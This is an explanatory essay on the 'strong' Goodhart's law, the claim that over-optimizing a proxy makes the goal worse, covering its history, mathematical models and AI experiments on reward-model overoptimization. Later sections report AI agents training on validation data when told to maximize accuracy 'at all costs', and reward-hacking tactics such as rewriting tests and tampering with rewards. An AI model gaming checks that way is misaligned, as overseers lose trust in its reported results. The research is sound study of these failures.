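# The strong version of Goodhart's law: when pushing a proxy too hard makes the goal worse

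## What the essay claims

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Writers now apply it to exam results, publication counts and the scores used to train AI systems. In each case, people have a *goal* that is often hard to measure or optimize directly, so they optimize a measurable *proxy* instead. In *Too much efficiency makes everything worse*, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2022) proposed that optimizing a proxy effectively makes the goal worse, and he called this the strong version of Goodhart's law. He argued from overfitting, a common problem in machine learning, and held that the same thing happens in schools, markets and governments.

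### Goodhart's law

In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recounts how the original law came out of a forecasting failure at the Bank of England. The Bank had asked him to find out whether income and interest rates could predict the demand for money in Britain, meaning how much money people and firms would hold. The results, published in 1970, suggested a quite stable relationship. The Bank used them as one argument for lifting the direct credit controls that had bound the main banks more or less continuously since 1939, because a stable relationship would let it manage the growth of money through interest rates alone. The relationship broke down within a couple of years. In 1972 and 1973, after the change of policy, broad money (a measure that includes interest-bearing deposits) grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain. Goodhart attributes much of this to the new policy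 itself, because banks were now competing so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money in a bank.

Goodhart also noticed that, in most developed countries, the relationship failed most clearly for whichever definition of money the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. That observation became a "jocular footnote" in a paper for a 1975 conference in Sydney, which the Reserve Bank of Australia lists as the first reference to the law. In its usual form, the law is that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, adds that these regularities are real but depend heavily on the institutions in force while the data accumulated.

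The more familiar wording comes from the anthropologist Strathern (1997), whose paper *'Improving ratings'* is about the spread of national audits of British universities. She wrote of examinations, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was drawing on Keith Hoskin, who had written a year earlier that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure".

All these wordings are about a measure becoming less useful. For example, a central bank loses a forecasting tool, or an examiner can no longer tell able students from coached ones. This does not mean that the economy or the education is any worse than before. Sohl-Dickstein's law is the stronger claim that pushing a proxy too hard makes the goal itself worse.

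### Overfitting

A machine-learning model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them in small steps to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are on a set of examples. In Sohl-Dickstein's illustration, a researcher wants a model that labels pictures correctly as cats, dogs, frogs or trucks, and will judge it by its accuracy on a standard test set. Training on the test pictures would be cheating, so the researcher uses a separate training set. Accuracy is also a poor training signal, because a tiny change to one parameter usually leaves the number of right answers the same, which gives the researcher no way to tell which direction to move it. The researcher therefore uses the cross-entropy loss, a smooth quantity that is low when the model assigns a high probability to the right label. The proxy differs from the goal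 in both the pictures and the score.

At first, the model improves on both the training pictures and the test pictures, because the two sets are similar. Later, it improves on the training set by fitting quirks of those pictures that do not appear in others. A model overfits when it keeps improving on its training data but does not improve as much on new data, or gets worse.

Engineers' standard defences include regularization and early stopping. Regularization penalizes extreme solutions during optimization, often in proportion to the squared size of the parameters. Early stopping ends the optimization when performance on the goal, measured on held-back data, starts to worsen. Engineers rely on early stopping to protect the model's performance. This is some evidence that, in machine learning at least, pushing the proxy too hard does make performance on the goal worse, because if performance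 on new data only ever levelled off, early stopping would do little except save computing time.

### Stall, decline and net harm

According to Sohl-Dickstein, optimizing a proxy also improves the goal for as long as the two have "useable similarity" left to exploit. Then the goal levels off while the proxy keeps improving, which he identifies with the ordinary Goodhart's law. If the optimization continues, the goal often starts to get worse. He states the strong version as follows: "When a measure becomes a target, if it is effectively optimized ..."

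He then restates the claim in a much stronger form, writing that under over-optimization the goal "will instead grow much worse than if you had done nothing at all". A goal can fall far below its best value and still be better than it was at the start, so evidence for the first version of the claim doesn't necessarily support the second.

While the proxy keeps improving, the goal can stop improving (a *stall*) or fall from its peak (a *decline*). If the goal ends below where it stood before any optimization, the result is *net harm*.

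A small example from the forum discussion *Constructing Goodhart* makes the difference concrete. Choose two numbers x and y subject to x² + y² = 2, with the goal of making x + y as large as possible. The best choice is x = y = 1, which gives 2. Now suppose that y is hard to measure, and somebody maximizes x alone. They end at x = √2 and y = 0, where the sum is about 1.41, so the goal has declined from its peak. Whether they have also done net harm depends on where they began:

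| Starting point | Goal at the start | Goal at its peak | Goal at the end | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.5, y ≈ 1.32 | 1.82 | 2 | 1.41 | decline and net harm |
| x = −0.5, y ≈ 1.32 | 0.82 | 2 | 1.41 | decline, but a net gain |

The same discussion includes a more everyday example, a nail factory so perfectionist that it makes far too few nails. Setting a target for the number of nails helps for a while because the factory starts with a lot of room for improvement. If managers keep pushing for more nails, they will eventually pass the best balance between quantity and quality.

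Whether overfitting leaves the goal worse than before training can also depend on how the goal is measured. Suppose an untrained classifier for ten kinds of picture gives every label a probability of one in ten. Its accuracy is 10 per cent, and its cross-entropy loss is ln 10, about 2.3. After heavy overfitting, suppose it labels 85 per cent of new pictures correctly and with near certainty, but gives the right label a probability of two in a billion on the other 15 per cent. Each of those mistakes adds about 20 to the total loss, so the average loss is roughly 0.15 × 20 = 3.0. The loss is now worse than before training, even though accuracy has risen from 10 to 85 per cent. Sohl-Dickstein's remark that the goal will often "diverge towards infinity" can only refer to a loss or some similar unbounded error, since accuracy cannot fall below zero.

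He is inconsistent about how often this happens. He opens by writing that greater efficiency "can sometimes" lead to worse outcomes, but he uses "will" in the law itself. In a September 2023 post, *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk*, he writes that efficient pursuit of a proxy "often" makes the true goal much worse. He also concedes in a footnote that his summary of overfitting leaves out a lot of variation, and he later grants that a model with far more capacity than its task requires may escape the damage. The "often" version is the one worth testing, because a single clear case of hard optimization without a decline would refute "will", and his exception for very large models comes close to being such a case.

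### Neighbouring ideas

Sohl-Dickstein gave the phenomenon a new name because he thought that no existing term quite covered it. Overfitting, he notes, refers to the proxy becoming better than the goal. That is a gap between two numbers, and it can widen while both are still improving. The strong version concerns an absolute fall in the goal. (In the body of the essay he is looser, and uses "overfitting" for the stall and the decline alike.)

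Sohl-Dickstein lists Campbell's law among the concepts that are related but not identical, without explaining the difference. The two ideas are closer than his list suggests. The American psychologist Donald Campbell held that the more heavily people use a social indicator for decisions, the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In 1976 he applied this to achievement tests, the same example that opens Sohl-Dickstein's essay. Campbell argued that once scores become the goal of teaching, they lose their value as indicators and also distort the education. His point about distorting education is already a claim about the goal. But his wording does not describe the curve, in which the goal first improves, then gets worse and may end up below its starting level.

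Sohl-Dickstein considers "Goodhart's curse" the closest related concept, but its definition includes a particular cause, the optimizer's curse. Someone who uses imperfect estimates to choose the best of many options will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high. This explains why the chosen option turns out worse than expected and why the gap between proxy and goal grows. As he points out, it does not explain why the goal should get worse in absolute terms, so defending the strong version requires another mechanism.

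Three days after publication, he added a note crediting the researcher Leo Gao with pointing him to a recent paper that used the term "overoptimization", which he thought was a good term. Researchers now use it for optimizing a proxy past the point where the goal peaks.

### From classifiers to society

The essay is more than a note on terminology because it extends the argument from machine learning to social cases. For each case, Sohl-Dickstein lists a goal, a proxy and a bad result. Schools judged by test scores teach to the test. Cash bonuses for publications lead to incorrect or trivial papers and paper mills. Elections select for skill at manipulating opinion, and easy sharing of ideas leads to filter bubbles and conspiracy theories. He also includes addiction, obesity, the inequalities of capitalism, and the familiar thought experiment of an AI-run factory that converts the solar system,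 including the factory's owners, into paperclips. He calls the examples "possibly facile" and is similarly tentative about the remedies he borrows from machine learning.

The caveat is fair. None of the examples includes a curve, and they do not all illustrate the same outcome. The paperclip factory is constructed to end in net harm. Obesity looks like a decline at most, because net harm would require a population with plentiful rich food to be less healthy than it was without it. The wealth disparities example is a complaint about distribution, and it is unclear what peak the decline is supposed to have started from.

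The mechanisms also differ. Training a classifier does not change the test pictures, but teachers, candidates and researchers change their behaviour when a measure begins to matter to them, as the banks did in Goodhart's story. The social cases may therefore be real without being overfitting, and a cure for one problem need not work on the other.

Sohl-Dickstein knows that no one has formally linked the mathematics of overfitting to problems in economics and political science. He urges scientists to build those links, and admits that his own suggestions, such as calculating the optimal power of trade unions, would be hard to carry out.

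He closes by writing that the strong version "underlies most of my personal fears around AI", because AI promises to make almost every task more efficient within a short time. In the 2023 post, he argues that many institutions work only because people pursue their proxies inefficiently. For example, a US presidential candidate needs 270 electoral votes, and the system serves the public as long as winning them roughly coincides with governing well. If AI makes the pursuit of many such proxies more efficient at once, he expects institutions to break in unexpected places at the same time, which would also weaken society's ability to repair them.

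### The author and his later view

Sohl-Dickstein earned a doctorate in computational neuroscience before working on neural networks, and in 2026 he was at the AI company Anthropic. He keeps his blog for ideas "too weird, incomplete, or off-topic" for an academic paper. Outside the field, the essay left Every's writer "particularly excited", and Every's *the optimal level of optimization* applied its idea to everyday life. A commenter in another online discussion objected that Sohl-Dickstein states his law as a fact without a theorem to back it.

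In a later essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (March 2023), Sohl-Dickstein questioned whether a very intelligent machine would pursue any single goal consistently. He had some volunteers rank 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and others rank them by coherence. Within each category, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The study was a pilot with 14 participants, all acquaintances, and those who judged coherence often disagreed.

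In a later, larger test, *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues split the errors of AI models into bias, the consistent part, and variance, the part that changes between attempts. On science questions, coding tasks and safety tests, variance made up a larger share of the errors the longer the models reasoned or acted. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions and more erratic on the hardest ones, though the second result was less clear.

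If that pattern holds, a capable AI is less likely to be the relentless optimizer of the paperclip story. The pattern doesn't count against the strong version of Goodhart's law, which applies only when optimization is effective. Hägele and colleagues also believe that their tasks involved no meaningful mismatch between the training objective and the intended one, so the experiments could not have revealed this kind of Goodhart effect. They worry that when the objective is badly specified, the mismatch would come to dominate the error, because other sources of error shrink as models become more capable. They conclude that research on misspecified goals becomes relatively more important. In any case, Sohl-Dickstein's main fear in the 2023 post was about people and organizations using AI, and he listed the single-minded rogue machine separately as a low-probability risk.

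## Mathematical models of when the goal gets worse

Sohl-Dickstein relies on experience with training models and on one small experiment rather than a theorem, and he admits that researchers don't fully understand the causes. Others have built mathematical models in which optimizing a proxy hurts the goal. The harm can come from a learner with just enough capacity to fit its data, from random error in the proxy, or from something valuable that the proxy leaves out.

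Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort Goodhart effects into four types by cause:

- *Regressional*: choosing the highest scores also means choosing the luckiest errors.
- *Extremal*: the relationship that held at ordinary scores breaks down at extreme ones, as when a wind gauge misreads speeds beyond its design limits.
- *Causal*: the intervention itself cuts the link between proxy and goal, as when a teacher simply alters the marks.
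- *Adversarial*: other people with aims of their own exploit the proxy.

They count any collapse in the statistical relationship between proxy and goal as a Goodhart effect, so a case can belong to one of these types without the goal getting any worse.

### A model with just enough capacity

In the essay's experiment, Sohl-Dickstein fits curves to the same ten data points using models of different sizes. A model with 4 parameters cannot pass through all ten points, so it approximates them with a smooth curve. One with 10,000 parameters passes through all of them and stays smooth in between. The model with 10 parameters also passes through every point, but it swings to extreme values elsewhere, so its predictions for new inputs are very poor.

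A model with ten parameters can usually fit ten data points exactly in only one way. That fit has to reproduce the measurement error in every point, and it may need very large parameters whose effects cancel out at those points and nowhere else.

For a smaller example, suppose a quantity always equals 1, but measuring it at x = 1 and x = 1.1 gives 1.0 and 1.1 because the second reading is slightly off. Fitting a constant, which has one parameter, gives 1.05. A straight line has two parameters, so exactly one line, y = x, fits both readings. At x = 10 it predicts 10, which is wrong by 9. Before training, with both parameters at zero, the line would have predicted 0 and been wrong by only 1.

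With 10,000 parameters there are infinitely many perfect fits. In simple models like these, the usual training method finds the one with the smallest parameters, which tends to be smooth. As models grow, their error on new data therefore often falls, rises to a peak near the size that can only just fit the training data, and then falls again. Researchers call this *double descent*. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) points out that classical statistical theory did not predict the second fall.

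Matched capacity can produce a decline in the goal, and can cause net harm if there is no limit on the size of an error. But the essay's experiment compares finished models of different sizes rather than tracking the goal while a single model trains. It therefore illustrates where hard optimization can end up, but not how the goal rises and then falls along the way.

### A proxy with random error

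In a footnote, Sohl-Dickstein argues that the optimizer's curse, the tendency to pick overrated options, cannot make the goal itself fall. The simplest model supports him. El-Mhamdi and Hoang treat the proxy as the goal plus an independent error, and optimization as keeping only the candidates with the highest proxy scores. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, then on average half of any proxy score is error. A score of 4 therefore predicts a goal value of 2, and a score of 8 predicts a goal value of 4. Harder selection widens the gap between proxy and goal, but the expected goal value keeps rising however hard one selects.

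Other kinds of error give different results. The table compares two kinds of similar average size. The goal is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a random choice gives 0.5 on average. Exponential errors become rarer by the same factor with each equal step up in size. Power-law errors have a heavier tail, so very large ones are still rare but much more common than very large exponential errors.

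| Candidates kept | Average goal, exponential error | Average goal, power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Proxy above 1 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Proxy above 2 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Proxy above 11 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

(The exponential errors average 0.10. The power-law errors average 0.08, and their density falls with the power 3.5 of their size.)

The last column falls because, with power-law errors, better candidates lose their advantage as the threshold rises. The best possible candidate has a goal value of 1 and the worst has 0, so to score above 2, the best needs an error above 1 and the worst needs an error above 2. The best is 5.7 times as likely to succeed. To score above 11, they need errors above 10 and 11, and the best is only 1.3 times as likely to succeed. At extreme scores, selection picks candidates with large errors almost regardless of their goal value, and the average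 goal value drifts back to 0.5. With exponential errors, the best candidate is about 22,000 times as likely as the worst to pass any threshold above 1, so the average goal value levels off.

The goal therefore stalls in the exponential case and declines without net harm in the power-law case. As long as the error is independent of the goal, selection cannot cause net harm on average, because a better candidate has at least as good a chance of clearing any threshold as a worse one. Sohl-Dickstein's footnote is right about net harm under these conditions but wrong to rule out a decline, since selecting for luck can cause one by itself if large errors are common enough.

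El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this decline the "strong" Goodhart's law, so their term does not require net harm. They estimate that when errors have heavy tails, a proxy with a 0.9 correlation to the goal may become counterproductive when used to select fewer than the top 49 per cent of candidates. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about 14 per cent. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. This problem disappears if the goal has a sufficiently heavier tail than the error, because the highest scores then come mostly from exceptional candidates.

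Kwa and colleagues (2024) also studied heavy-tailed errors, and applied their results to AI training. Developers often penalize a model for moving too far from its starting behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025), Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty isn't a reliable safeguard when errors are heavy-tailed. There is always some way of behaving that earns an arbitrarily high proxy reward and a low true reward while incurring only a small penalty.

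### Errors that depend on the goal

Independence is a strong assumption. It means that a terrible option is no more likely to be overrated than a good one, and that the proxy is as reliable in unusual circumstances as in ordinary ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang doubt that it holds for an algorithm that changes its own environment, such as a recommender system that alters its users' tastes.

Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption that goal and error are independent. This changes little if the two are jointly normal. With equal variances, for example, the expected goal at a score of 4 is still 2, whatever the correlation between goal and error. Joint normality makes the expected goal a straight-line function of the score, so it cannot rise and then fall.

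Outside that case, small changes can matter a great deal. Suppose the goal is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error is normal with standard deviation 2. If the error is independent, the expected goal is a fifth of the score and rises without limit. Now suppose the proxy becomes perfectly accurate for every option whose goal is more than one unit from the average. This added accuracy lowers the expected goal at very high scores, because errors no longer raise the scores of exceptional options, and almost all of the very high scores go to middling options with large errors. As the threshold rises, the expected goal now approaches only 1.

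Selection can do net harm when bad options have the heaviest error tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but extreme errors are more common for worse options. As selection tightens, the expected goal falls without limit. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the goal averages 1 and cannot go below 0, and large errors occur with low values of the goal. For one choice of parameters, candidates scoring above 20 have an average goal of about 1/400. Majka and El-Mhamdi use the word "strong" only for cases like this, where the goal approaches its minimum. A lighter error tail makes the goal fall faster in their example, so heavy tails are not the only concern.

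El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is. They sampled 100,000 versions of the algorithm and found a correlation of 0.8 between the proxy and the goal. The highest goal score was 56,539, but the version with the highest proxy score scored only 986 on the goal. They call the simulation suggestive but not compelling. Without the average goal score across all versions, it is unclear whether 986 represents net harm or only a steep decline.

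Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use the heavy-tail results to argue for a limit on how hard developers optimize general-purpose AI. They think that the strong form is plausibly the default, because the favourable cases require narrow conditions, and that nobody can tell in advance when further optimization will start to make the goal worse. Their claim about prediction is persuasive, since that point depends on extreme errors that ordinary data hardly ever contain. Their claim that the strong form is the default is weaker, because heavy tails alone only bring the goal back to its average, and net harm requires errors that favour bad options. How often real proxies have such errors is an empirical question.

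### A proxy that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider a proxy with no random error. In their model, people want more of each of several features of the world, but every feature uses limited resources. The proxy includes only some of the features. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimization converges, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the optimizer could still reduce an omitted feature and use the freed resources to increase one that the proxy includes.

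The circle example from *Constructing Goodhart* shows how such a trade becomes harmful. The proxy is x, the goal is x + y, and the two variables are constrained to the circle x² + y² = 2. Each small increase in x lowers y by x/y times as much. At x = 0.5, y falls about 0.38 times as fast as x rises. Beyond x = 1, y falls faster than x rises, so the goal declines, and by x = 1.4 y is falling seven times as fast. If the optimizer started at x = 0.5, the goal drops below its starting value once x passes about 1.32.

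Their main theorem gives a condition under which optimizing any incomplete proxy will eventually push the goal below any given level, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough. For every level of the goal, the set of feasible states that reach it must be *compact*, which here means that the set includes its boundary and that every feature in it stays within finite limits. To illustrate the result, they model a recommender whose designers value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, variety and community well-being. If it optimizes only the first two, total value rises, levels off and then falls below its starting point. Optimizing any other pair of features also ends in a net loss.

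In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth objects that the result depends heavily on the proviso about how far a feature can fall. He takes happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can go below zero, with the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and the goal x + y. Maximizing happiness alone ends with no beauty and a goal of about 4.25. That is a loss for a world that starts at (3, 3), where the goal is 6, but a gain for one that starts at (2, 2), where it is 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. It is also too demanding, because it excludes any goal with a worst possible value, and proxies can clearly fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

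Neth replaces it with two simpler conditions. *Minimal Balance* requires that the best achievable state always include more than the minimum of some omitted feature. Maximizing the proxy must then miss the best state, although the result may still be better than the starting point. *Actual Balance* requires that some omitted feature be above its minimum now, and that every achievable state with that feature at its minimum be worse than the status quo. This guarantees net harm in the long run. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) but not at (2, 2). Neth finds it plausible because the world is already somewhat well-rounded, but it comes close to assuming the conclusion. One would want to know whether it holds for a particular proxy before optimizing that proxy.

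In the opening post of *Constructing Goodhart*, John Wentworth found it surprisingly hard to build a model in which optimizing a reasonable proxy is worse than doing nothing. If a factory's settings are random, a change that increases the number of nails is as likely to improve their size as to spoil it. Real organizations don't start from random settings, he argues. People have usually made the improvements that are possible without trade-offs, so pushing one measure further must hurt another. Even then, the overall goal may improve for a while, as in the perfectionist nail factory. The proxy also remains safe to use for some decisions. Counting nails is a bad guide to choosing the mould but a good guide to buying machines, because the number of machines affects the value of the nails only through how many the factory makes.

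Wentworth's argument also shows a limit of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. The theorem assumes that more of one good thing always leaves fewer resources for the rest, so it doesn't cover features that support each other, such as health and learning.

Neth also notes that a proxy can include every feature and still be wrong, for example by giving them the wrong weights. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) take up this criticism and ask how accurate a proxy must be to rule out disaster. Their simplest example is a railway junction with two trains. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for a crash, 0. If a proxy copies the first three values but gives the crash 1.0, a strong optimizer will choose the crash, although a random setting would have been worth 0.5 on average. More generally, if there are finitely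 many states and people regard none of them as perfect, a single wrong value can produce the worst outcome. But this result concerns the worst-case error. If the proxy had valued the crash at 0.1, the optimizer would still have chosen the setting worth 0.9.

### Capable agents and catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent to keep it safe. The agent knows its environment and perfectly maximizes a fixed proxy that scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. Their baseline is the value of acting with no knowledge, which they regard as useless but harmless. Competently maximizing a reward unrelated to human wishes would be much worse, because the agent would rearrange the world to suit that reward. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold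 between the values of these two behaviors, so a catastrophe as they define it is a form of net harm.

To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least D/p bits of information about what people want. Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. D grows as the threshold moves further above the value of pursuing an unrelated reward. The proof assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, or about which outcomes the agent can reach.

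How alarming this is depends on the numbers assumed. If the threshold is 0.5, an unrelated reward yields about 0.01, and p is one in a billion, then D is about 2.3 bits and the minimum is 2.3 billion bits, or roughly 300 megabytes, which is small for AI training data. Marklund and colleagues get millions or billions of terabytes for a coding agent because they suppose that specifying even one safe outcome might take terabytes.

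They also prove that limited optimization can help. If some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others, then however little information the designer can pass on, there is a proxy that the agent can improve on the starting point by pursuing gently enough. But maximizing that proxy fully leads to catastrophe if it contains less information than the minimum and the assumptions of the first theorem hold. Together, the two results reproduce the pattern Sohl-Dickstein describes, in which optimization first helps and then does net harm.

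The least plausible assumption is that outcomes have unrelated values, so an agent that learns one outcome is safe learns nothing about an almost identical one. An extension lets the agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. Human preferences are surely more regular than that, so the bound may greatly overstate how much a designer has to specify. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether the result applies to AI systems that stop learning before release and do not explicitly maximize anything afterwards.

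In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy refine the baseline, defining it as what would happen if nobody deployed the agent, including any progress people would make without it. They measure the degree of catastrophe by how far performance falls from this baseline towards the value of a world unrelated to human preferences. A robot that knocks over a vase performs only slightly below the baseline.

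This is a stricter test than comparing the goal with its value before optimization. In their worked example, the baseline is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the present state of the world and 3.7 from expected human improvements, while an unrelated world is worth 0. An agent that froze everything in place would score 4.1. Nothing would be worse than on the day of the agent's release, but the score would be almost halfway from the baseline to 0.

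## Experiments on AI systems

Sohl-Dickstein considers it an extremely general result that training a model too hard makes it worse at the real goal. Researchers also optimize a proxy when they compare finished models on a shared test set and keep the best one. Thousands of papers have now used the same test pictures. New models have mostly not gotten worse on fresh pictures as their scores on the shared ones rose, although the strong version suggests that they should have.

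### Reused benchmarks

In 2019 Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two standard collections of labelled pictures, by repeating the original procedures. Models were noticeably less accurate on the new pictures, but Bertran, Roth and Wu recount in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) that improvements on the old test sets largely carried over to the new ones. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) adds that ImageNet models kept nearly the same ranking. The lower accuracy is therefore a gap between the proxy (accuracy on the old test sets) and the goal (accuracy on new pictures), not a decline in the goal. Roelofs and colleagues studied more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website where entrants can check their standing on a public leaderboard as they work. The final rankings, which used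 separate data, showed little sign of serious overfitting.

Bertran and colleagues suspect that successful strategies are too simple to carry much information about the quirks of one test set. They tested this with AI agents, built on Claude Opus, that wrote and trained models for eight tasks. An agent searched for up to several hundred rounds. After each round, it saw only its score on a validation set (data held back for comparing models). Its performance on further data that it never saw kept pace with that score. A second agent then received no validation data, only a summary of at most 32 tokens (word fragments) describing the first agent's strategy. It matched the first agent's score to within 5 per cent, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints.

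Bertran and colleagues then gave agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximize validation accuracy "at all costs". For several tasks they also made cheating more rewarding, by shrinking the validation set or adding wrong labels. The agents often trained on the validation examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 per cent better than the result on unseen data, which stalled or declined as the validation score kept rising. Short summaries no longer reproduced the gains. Hundreds of attempts had done little harm when the agent saw only a score, so the amount of detail the optimizer gets about the proxy seems to matter more than the number of attempts.

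Performance can also decline without any cheating. Engineers usually choose a model's training settings by trying many combinations and keeping whichever does best on validation data. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed seven large collections of such searches. They excluded the 38.5 per cent of searches that hardly improved on the initial settings at any point. In about 60 per cent of the rest, the final choice did as well on separate test data as any earlier choice. In about 10 per cent, it did worse than the default or the first settings tried, so the search did net harm. The remaining 30 per cent lost part of their gains, though some of the milder losses may be noise, because any drop from the best earlier test result counted as a loss.

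### Optimizing against a reward model

Developers who want an AI assistant to give helpful answers cannot have people judge every answer it produces during training. Instead, they collect a limited number of human judgements about which of two answers is better and train a *reward model* to predict those judgements. The reward model's score is the proxy for helpfulness.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when developers push a proxy for human judgement too far. Tracking the goal with real people would have required too many judgements, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to measure it instead. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these comparisons to train the proxies, which were smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

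The experiments optimized the proxy in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, a language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. In *reinforcement learning*, training adjusts the language model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence between the optimized model's answers and the original model's. In a simple case from OpenAI's explanation of the method, one keeps sampling until an answer falls within a chosen set, and the KL divergence is the negative logarithm of the chance that a single answer would fall there. Requiring an answer from the top thousandth therefore gives ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. Best-of-n is slightly less strict, with a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

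As optimization increased, the goal first rose and then fell. Writing d for √KL, and setting the original model's average score to zero, Gao and colleagues found that two formulas described the goal R well:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In the first formula, α is the initial rate at which the goal improves, and β controls how quickly the improvement wears off. Both values depend on the method and the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after testing up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

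With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the best-of-n formula gives:

| Samples per answer (n) | KL divergence | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 1.25 (peak) |
| 60,000 | 10 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 0 |

At 60,000 samples, the goal has lost only 7 per cent of its peak value. With these numbers, net harm would require more than 200 billion samples for every answer, which is impractical.

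Net harm would come much sooner in reinforcement learning. Under the second formula, the goal returns to zero when d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak, whatever the values of α and β. Without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If the formula holds that far, a developer who trains about 2.7 times as long as needed to reach the peak will lose the entire gain, and further training will do net harm.

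These curves are averages over many questions, and the curves for individual questions are much more erratic. One question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris. Its proxy score was 0.90, against 0.23 for the sponge, but its gold score was −0.34. At 30,000 samples, the top answer by proxy score was a pothole, which had a slightly higher gold score than the sponge.

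Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on (the extremal type of Goodhart effect). For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to favour length without limit. They also note that the gold model is only a stand-in for human judgement, which can itself miss what people want, so their curves leave out part of the problem.

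### Tests of the remedies

In Gao and colleagues' tests, the usual penalty on KL divergence raised the proxy score at a given divergence without measurably improving the goal score. The penalty made the goal score level off earlier in training, an effect similar to early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Better reward models helped more. β fell smoothly as the reward models grew. More training data also raised the goal score and reduced overoptimization, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference to the goal score, but training on 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially.

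Collecting fresh judgements during training should also help, because the reward model then learns about the kinds of answer the language model has begun to produce. Gao and colleagues calculate that covering the same distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add βd log k to the goal. With a single reward model, the goal has risen by exactly βd at its peak, so covering that distance in three rounds would slightly more than double the gain. This calculation, which Gao and colleagues did not test, assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances simply add up.

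Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started with a better score on the goal and gained less from optimization, but its goal score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and goal scores was almost the same. This result is relevant to Sohl-Dickstein's fear of greater efficiency, since a more capable model might have been expected to exploit a flawed proxy faster.

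This is only mildly reassuring, because they tried just two sizes and considered their models too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They expected that the formulas might break down for models that could. More recent systems have more ways to cheat. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), lists agents' tactics such as rewriting the tests meant to check their work and tampering with the reward itself.

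In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) ran reinforcement learning in small simulated worlds, such as grids with rewards at certain squares. They drew a true reward at random and mixed it with a second random reward to produce proxies of varying accuracy. The true reward declined from its peak in 19.3 per cent of cases, but that figure depends on how they generated the worlds and rewards, so it isn't an estimate for real systems. Early stopping can prevent the decline completely, but it involves a trade-off.

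Their explanation is geometric. The possible behaviours form a many-sided solid, and each reward points in some direction through it. If the proxy points roughly the same way as the goal, moving in the proxy's direction improves both until the path hits a wall. The optimizer can then keep improving the proxy only by moving along the wall, which may lead away from the goal.

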